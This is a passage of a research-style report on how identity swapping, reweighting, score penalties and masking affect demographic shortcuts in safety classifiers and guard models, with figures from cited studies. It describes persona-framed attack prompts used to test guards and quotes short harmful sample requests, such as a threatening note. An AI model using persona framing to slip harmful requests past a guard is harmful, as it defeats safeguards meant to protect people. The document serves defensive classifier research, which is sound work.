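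| Persona | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | 100 | 200 |
| Female driver | 200 | 100 |
| Male nurse | 200 | 100 |
| Male driver | 100 | 200 |

Women, men, nurses and drivers each have 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. But female drivers and male nurses appear twice as often in harmful prompts as in harmless ones. A naive Bayes classifier that counted only single traits could not use this pattern, but a neural network can learn combinations of traits.

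Balancing every combination of traits would solve the problem in principle, but ten two-valued traits already produce 1,024 combinations. Schwartz and Stanovsky add that balancing every combination of words, up to the length of the longest text, would leave a classifier nothing to learn. A safety developer can avoid this by balancing combinations of personal details but not combinations of details and requests. The classifier could still learn that "I'm thirteen" matters when someone wants to buy beer.

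Balanced labels also help less if many are wrong. ToxiGen labelled statements by the examples GPT-3 had been shown, not by what it wrote. When people checked 8,960 of the training statements, they agreed with only 58% of the toxic labels on statements generated without ALICE, and 67% on those generated with it. At least 90% of the harmless labels were right with either method. Training on the wrong toxic labels would penalise a classifier for letting through statements about minorities that are not clearly toxic.

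People from different groups may also disagree about the right label. *ModelCitizens* (2025) reports new labels for 2,520 ToxiGen posts from annotators inside and outside the group each post concerns. Harmless persona prompts might need a similar check when the request touches on a group's own experience.

A language model may write the harmless personas as stereotypes. If all the harmless prompts from mothers are about baking and packing lunches, none are about network security or knives. The numbers of harmful and harmless prompts from mothers would be balanced, but a real mother's harmless question about an unstereotypical topic would still resemble only the harmful prompts.

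### The cost in missed attacks

Removing a shortcut can lower recall, because the shortcut also helped the classifier catch attacks. In the earlier worked example, the persona marker added 2.30 to the log-odds. An attack with log-odds of −1.0 from its wording alone would reach 1.30 with the marker (a probability of 0.79). After balancing, it stays at −1.0 (a probability of 0.27), and the classifier misses it.

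However, balancing would help the classifier catch attacks that have no persona, because the lack of a persona marker would no longer lower their scores. A test made entirely of persona attacks would miss this improvement and show only the loss.

Surana's method of weighting rare combinations of identity group and label has a similar trade-off. The table covers the four groups with enough toxic comments to measure both effects. The first column of figures gives the BPSN AUC and the second gives the BNSP AUC, both described earlier.

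| Group mentioned | Harmless comment about the group ranked correctly | Toxic comment about the group ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| White people | 78.0% → 88.4% | 94.8% → 83.0% |
| Christians | 91.2% → 97.2% | 95.1% → 83.1% |
| Women | 88.0% → 94.0% | 95.4% → 85.2% |
| Men | 86.5% → 92.5% | 96.4% → 85.7% |

For all four groups, the loss on toxic comments was larger than the gain on harmless ones. The classifier also became no better at telling toxic from harmless comments about the same group. The weighting seems mainly to have lowered the scores of comments that mention a group, toxic or not.

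It did not consistently equalise error rates at a fixed threshold either. Compared with comments that mention no group, the extra error rate for comments about gay people fell from 16.5 to 12.6 percentage points, but the extra error rate for comments about Black people rose from 16.7 to 22.8.

Guard models can lose much more recall. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), fine-tuning a guard on harmful requests made it more likely to flag harmless ones with words like "kill", because the harmless training examples contained no such words. Adding harmless examples to correct this made the guard miss nearly all of one set of harmful requests in one setting. That study did not involve personas, but its result is a good reason to add harmless persona prompts in stages and measure recall after each stage, separately for attacks with and without personas.

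## Does swapping identities in the training data help or backfire?

Swapping identities in the training data can weaken a demographic shortcut, but the results so far are uneven. A developer who swaps identities only in the attack examples can spread the shortcut to more groups. The clearest evidence that editing training data can backfire comes from a different kind of edit, which changes an example's label.

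### How identity swapping works

The developer starts with a labelled prompt, such as the single mother's harmless question about cleaning products, and writes another version in which the speaker is a single father. Someone then checks that both versions deserve the same label, since some swaps change the correct label. The classifier trains on every version that passes.

Suppose a training set has 100 attacks, all from single mothers, such as "I'm a single mother. Write a note threatening to hurt my neighbour." It also has 100 harmless prompts, ten from single mothers and 90 with no persona. The table shows the number of harmful and harmless prompts after different swaps.

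| What the developer swaps | Single mothers | Single fathers | No persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 / 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 90 |
| Attacks only | 100 / 10 | 100 / 0 | 0 / 90 |
| Every prompt with a persona | 100 / 10 | 100 / 10 | 0 / 90 |
| Every prompt, written all three ways | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |

Before the swap, nothing in the training data links single fathers with harm. Swapping identities only in the attacks, including the threatening note, puts "I'm a single father" into 100 harmful prompts and no harmless ones. A harmless question about cleaning products that mentions being a single father then resembles those attacks.

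Swapping the harmless questions as well gives both parents the same counts, which should remove any difference between them. But ten in eleven prompts from either parent are still harmful, while every prompt without a persona is harmless, so the classifier can link self-description with harm. To remove that link and produce within-group label balance, the developer also has to write the attacks without personas and add personas to the plain harmless prompts.

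### Edits that change the label

Researchers use the word "counterfactual" for two opposite kinds of edit. An identity swap changes the identity but keeps the label, while the other kind changes whatever makes a text harmful, and so changes the label too. For example, *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) describes keeping a user's question but replacing a reply that gives illegal instructions with a refusal. The harmless "twins" in *HaloGuard 1.0* are also of this second kind. *HaloGuard 1.0* treats language more like a swapped identity, with both harmful and harmless examples in 46 languages so that the classifier doesn't learn to treat a language or script as a sign of an attack.

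The evidence of backfiring comes from *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* (Sen, Samory and colleagues, 2022), which studied edits that change a post's label. Its sexism data had 1,244 sexist posts, 1,610 non-sexist posts, and 912 sexist posts that crowdworkers had edited to be non-sexist. Its hate speech data had about 12,300 original posts and 10,900 edited by expert annotators, who made some hateful posts non-hateful and some non-hateful posts hateful.

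The researchers trained a simple word-based classifier (logistic regression) and BERT, first on the original posts alone, then on a mix of original and edited posts. Edited posts made up about half of the hate speech mix and a quarter of the sexism mix. One test set contained real posts from other collections that included gendered or identity terms, and the other was HateCheck. The table shows the error rates before and after adding edited posts.

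| Task and test set | Classifier | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, real posts | BERT | 36% → 43% | 44% → 24% |
| Hate speech, real posts | Word-based | 12% → 31% | 93% → 53% |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | BERT | 24% → 8% | 35% → 13% |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | Word-based | 45% → 50% | 47% → 28% |
| Sexism, real posts | BERT | 16% → 37% | 64% → 33% |
| Sexism, real posts | Word-based | 19% → 29% | 71% → 56% |
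| Sexism, HateCheck | BERT | 32% → 49% | 57% → 41% |
| Sexism, HateCheck | Word-based | 32% → 60% | 65% → 32% |

False positives rose in seven of the eight comparisons. In the exception, BERT learned to let through positive statements such as "I absolutely adore Muslims".

Sen and colleagues attribute the general rise to edits that change identity words. Suppose an annotator turns "Women can't drive" into "Some people can't drive" and changes the label from sexist to non-sexist. The sentences differ only in their subject, so the classifier learns to rely on the word "women" and may then flag a harmless post that contains it.

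Their comparison of different edits mostly supports this. On HateCheck, BERT's false positive rates were highest after training on edits to identity or gendered words, rather than on more general edits such as adding "not". On sexism posts from the original collection, the word-based classifier's false positive rate was 35% after training on gendered-word edits, 23% after general edits and 25% after a mixture.

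Some of the increase may be unrelated to identity. False negatives fell in all eight comparisons, so the classifiers had become stricter overall. Sen and colleagues did not report a separate false positive rate for posts without identity terms. The stricter classifiers did not always perform better. On sexism posts from the original collection, BERT's false positive rate rose from 21% to 41%, its false negative rate fell only from 17% to 9%, and its overall score got worse.

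These results don't show that identity swaps backfire. A swap changes the identity but keeps the label, so training should push the classifier to ignore the identity. The results do suggest a risk in writing harmless twins for persona attacks. If the attack comes from a single mother and its twin has no persona, motherhood is one of the differences between the harmful and harmless versions. The developer should keep the persona in both.

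### Training on swapped comments

Garg and colleagues compared label-preserving swaps with masking, which replaces every identity term with the same placeholder, and with a penalty that increases the training error when two versions of a comment get different scores.

They trained small neural networks on 160,000 Wikipedia comments, using 35 identity terms for the swaps, penalty and masking. They held out other terms to test whether the benefits carried over. The first three columns of figures show the counterfactual gap, which is the average difference in score between swapped versions. The last two show the scores of two sentences.

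| Training method | Gap: harmless comments | Gap: harmless templates | Gap: harmless comments, new terms | "Some people are gay" | "Some people are straight" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.140 | 0.180 | 0.091 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Swapped comments added | 0.127 | 0.226 | 0.087 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Strong penalty | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.076 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Masking | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

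Adding swapped comments reduced the gap on real comments by only 9% and increased it on the templates. One possible reason is that this method trains the classifier to label each version correctly, whereas the penalty directly trains it to give both versions equal scores. Overall ranking accuracy was about the same with every method.

Swaps had a much larger effect in *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection*, a 2025 paper by Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues. They took 2,649 posts that named a social group and swapped the group using four methods, each of which produced between 15,175 and 49,104 new posts. They then fine-tuned a Dutch BERT model on each set and tested it on short templates such as "hug ___" and "destroy ___". The table shows how much the predicted labels differed between groups (lower is better).

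| Swapping method | Harmless templates | Toxic templates |
|---|---|---|
| No swaps | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| Language model chooses the new group | 0.011 | 0.26 |
| Language model uses a fixed list | 0.001 | 0.32 |
| Program keeps swaps that a language model finds likely | 0.001 | 0.20 |
| Program swaps terms within a category | 0.003 | 0.28 |

Differences between groups nearly disappeared on harmless text but roughly doubled or tripled on toxic text. Bauer and colleagues suspect that unrealistic swaps added noise. One method changed "coming out as female" to "coming out as young". The classifiers may also have begun to treat most short phrases as harmless, which would make them consistent on "hug" but cause them to miss "destroy" for some groups. The paper doesn't report the error rates needed to check this.

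The extra training data might also explain part of the improvement. The researchers did not include a version trained on the same number of additional posts without swaps, which would have tested this.

### Combining swaps with reweighting

Sturman and colleagues designed their method for safety classifiers that a developer can use but can't retrain. Their small "ensemble" model takes 34 scores from three existing classifiers as input and produces new scores for four kinds of harm. It doesn't receive the text itself, so its errors depend partly on those classifiers.

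To train it, they had Google's PaLM model write harmful and harmless prompts with a blank for the social group. They also had it rewrite examples from an OpenAI data set, changing, for instance, "My Muslim friend went to mosque" to "My Hindu friend went to temple". Each version kept its original label. Another language model checked the swaps, and people reviewed those it flagged. One rejected swap turned a request for a "cool LGBTQ+ bar" into one for a "cool straight bar", which could seem exclusionary.

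The researchers removed 43 of about 16,000 prompts. That is surprisingly few, since human checkers in Fryer and colleagues' study rejected more than a third of the language model's rewrites about Islam. However, those checkers assessed more than the label.

The instructions for PaLM also show how speaker identity can become unbalanced by accident. They called for a persona and personal details in both harmful and harmless prompts, but only the instructions for harmless prompts included a rule to avoid the first and second person. If PaLM followed these instructions, self-descriptions would be more common among the harmful prompts, even if the target groups were balanced.

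Sturman and colleagues used two measures of fairness, neither of which needs a threshold. The first is average counterfactual variance:

average counterfactual variance = average, over all sets of swapped texts, of the variance of the scores within each set

If three versions of a restaurant question score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, their variance is about 0.047. If they all score 0.9, the variance is zero, even though the classifier is wrong about every version. The second measure, the sliced average, is the average score for one group, taken separately for harmless and harmful texts. It would reveal this problem.

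The sliced averages also determine the reweighting. The researchers first train an ensemble on the original data and measure its error for each group. For harmless texts, the error L is the sliced average, and for harmful texts it is one minus the sliced average. They then draw extra training examples from each group with this probability:

probability for group i = exp(βLᵢ) / Σ exp(βLⱼ)

A higher β concentrates the extra examples on the groups with the largest errors. If the average errors on harmless texts about two groups are 0.4 and 0.1, the first group gets 57% of the extra harmless examples when β is 1 and 95% when β is 10. A separate setting controls the weight of the extra examples in training.

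Compared with an ensemble trained on the original data, the corrected ensemble had 66% lower average variance for hate and 62% lower for violence. Variance uses squared differences, so if the improvement was even, the typical difference in scores fell by about 40%. The hate score for a request to make a funny meme celebrating Jewish culture fell from 0.39 to 0.01, while the score for a request to threaten Latinos rose from 0.11 to 0.94.

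On the original test set, a measure that combines precision and recall across thresholds fell slightly, by 1.8% for hate and 0.1% for violence. On the identity-balanced test set, it rose by about 14% for hate and by either 11% or 13% for violence, as the paper gives conflicting figures.

These results can't show how much the swaps helped, because the corrected ensemble had both swapped data and reweighting, while the original had neither. The ensemble improved partly by relying less on two biased input scores, whereas a guard model that reads text directly would have to learn a different correction.

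However, an additional experiment by Sturman and colleagues comes close to testing what happens when a developer adds mostly harmful examples. They changed the weight of the extra harmless examples and kept the other settings constant. The variance on harmless text rose by 2,044% with a weight of 0.01 and fell by 30% with a weight of 1. The size of the increase is hard to interpret because the original variance may have been tiny, but the direction supports swapping identities in both the harmful and the harmless examples.

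### ShieldGemma's training data

At least one guard model already uses swapped data. For the first ShieldGemma models, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (*ShieldGemma*, 2024) selected 15,000 of 134,000 mostly machine-written examples for people to label, and set aside 10,500 of those for training. A language model then found terms related to gender, race, ethnicity, sexual orientation or religion and replaced each with a random term from the same category. People removed bad swaps, and the rest kept their original labels.

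The swaps therefore varied the identity groups in the data, but the report doesn't measure their effect. It gives no results for a version trained without them and no error rates by group. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that swapping groups may still produce inconsistent labels.

Their procedure changes only identity terms that are already in the text, as in the third row of the mothers-and-fathers table. It could even out differences between groups while leaving identity terms more common in harmful text than in harmless text. No one seems to have published a test in 2025 or 2026 comparing the same guard model trained with and without identity swaps.

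### Penalising differences in score

Garg and colleagues' penalty adds a second term to the usual training error:

total error = labelling error + λ × average of |g(x) − g(x′)|

Here g(x) is the classifier's log-odds for the original text, and g(x′) is its log-odds for a swapped version. A larger λ penalizes differences between the two more heavily. The "strong penalty" in the earlier table used a λ of 5.

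The penalty nearly eliminated the gap for the 35 terms used in training, but reduced it by only about a sixth for new terms. This is a serious limit because persona data describes identities in far more ways than any list of terms does.

A strong penalty made the classifier miss more toxic comments about identity, so Garg and colleagues also tried applying it only to harmless comments. With a λ of 1, the gap on toxic comments still fell from 0.241 to 0.029. This may be because the network lost much of its ability to distinguish identity terms in any comment, toxic or harmless. A network trained this way with a λ of 5 represented the terms almost identically.

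A weaker penalty (λ = 0.05) was a better compromise. It halved the gap on harmless comments to 0.071. The share of toxic comments caught also varied slightly less between groups, whereas the strong penalty made it vary more.

Pinneri and Louizos tried a similar penalty on six current guard models, but they reworded a chatbot's answers instead of swapping identities. They needed no human labels because they calculated a target score for each answer from the guard's own scores for the different wordings. They then trained the guard to score every wording close to that target.

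Using the average score as the target made the guards flip their labels less often, but partly because they called more answers safe, and it lowered their accuracy. So the researchers used a target that usually leaned toward the less safe scores, except when a few unusually low scores skewed the set. With this target, the average flip rate fell by 45% to 81%, and accuracy rose by one to three percentage points for five of the six guards.

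The benefits did not always extend to unfamiliar styles. When the researchers rewrote answers in styles such as legal jargon or pirate talk, three of the six guards changed the label of confidently safe answers more often than before training. For the larger Granite Guardian model, the rate rose from 18.9% to 26.9%. A persona's dialect or unusual phrasing could also cause these label changes.

Using this method with identity swaps would add another risk, because the guard's own scores set the target. If the guard wrongly gives high harm scores to most versions of a question that include a persona, the penalty could raise the other versions' scores to match. Including a version without a persona would help only if the target stayed close to that version's score. It would be safer to base the target on a human label.

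### Masking identity terms

Masking identity terms with a placeholder guarantees equal scores for any two texts that differ only in those terms, but both scores can be wrong. In Garg and colleagues' experiment, the sentences about gay and straight people both scored 0.61 after masking, so at a threshold of 0.5 the classifier would flag both. It had learned to associate the placeholder with some of the toxicity that the original classifier had associated with particular groups.

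Masking can also hide the reason a text is harmful. "Women shouldn't be allowed in restaurants" is an attack on a group, while "Dogs shouldn't be allowed in restaurants" is an ordinary opinion about hygiene. A classifier that can't see the first word can't tell them apart. Using the same placeholder for every identity would solve this case, but it would still hide the difference between "That's so gay" and "That's so straight".

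*Hierarchical Adversarial Correction to Mitigate Identity Term Bias in Toxicity Detection* (Schäfer, Heid and Klinger, 2024) compares masking with adversarial correction on a large collection of online comments. In adversarial correction, a second classifier is trained to predict the group mentioned from the main model's internal representation of the text. The main model is trained to make that prediction harder, without removing any words. The method can hide either whether the text mentions any group or only which group it mentions.

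The table shows F1 scores for toxic comments. For the last two columns, the researchers trained the models without comments about religious groups to test how well the models would handle unfamiliar targets.

| Method | All comments | No religious group mentioned | Religious group mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| Masking | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Hide whether any group appears | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
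| Hide which group appears | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.59 |

Masking had the worst score in every column. This was probably partly because the automatic method masked too many words, 751 in all, including "world" and "europe". The adversarial results are better evidence that mentions of groups are useful. In the religion experiment, hiding whether any group appeared lowered the score on familiar comments from 0.65 to 0.58, whereas hiding only which group appeared barely lowered it.

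F1 on unfamiliar religious groups rose by only 0.02, and Schäfer and colleagues trained each model once, so the gain could be due to chance. F1 also doesn't show whether the models wrongly flagged fewer harmless comments about each group.

For persona-conditioned attacks, a developer would ideally hide the speaker's identity and keep the target's, but a word list can't distinguish the two. If someone writes, "I'm a single mother. Write a post saying single mothers shouldn't be allowed to vote," masking "single mother" removes an irrelevant fact about the speaker from the first sentence but also removes the target of the attack from the second.
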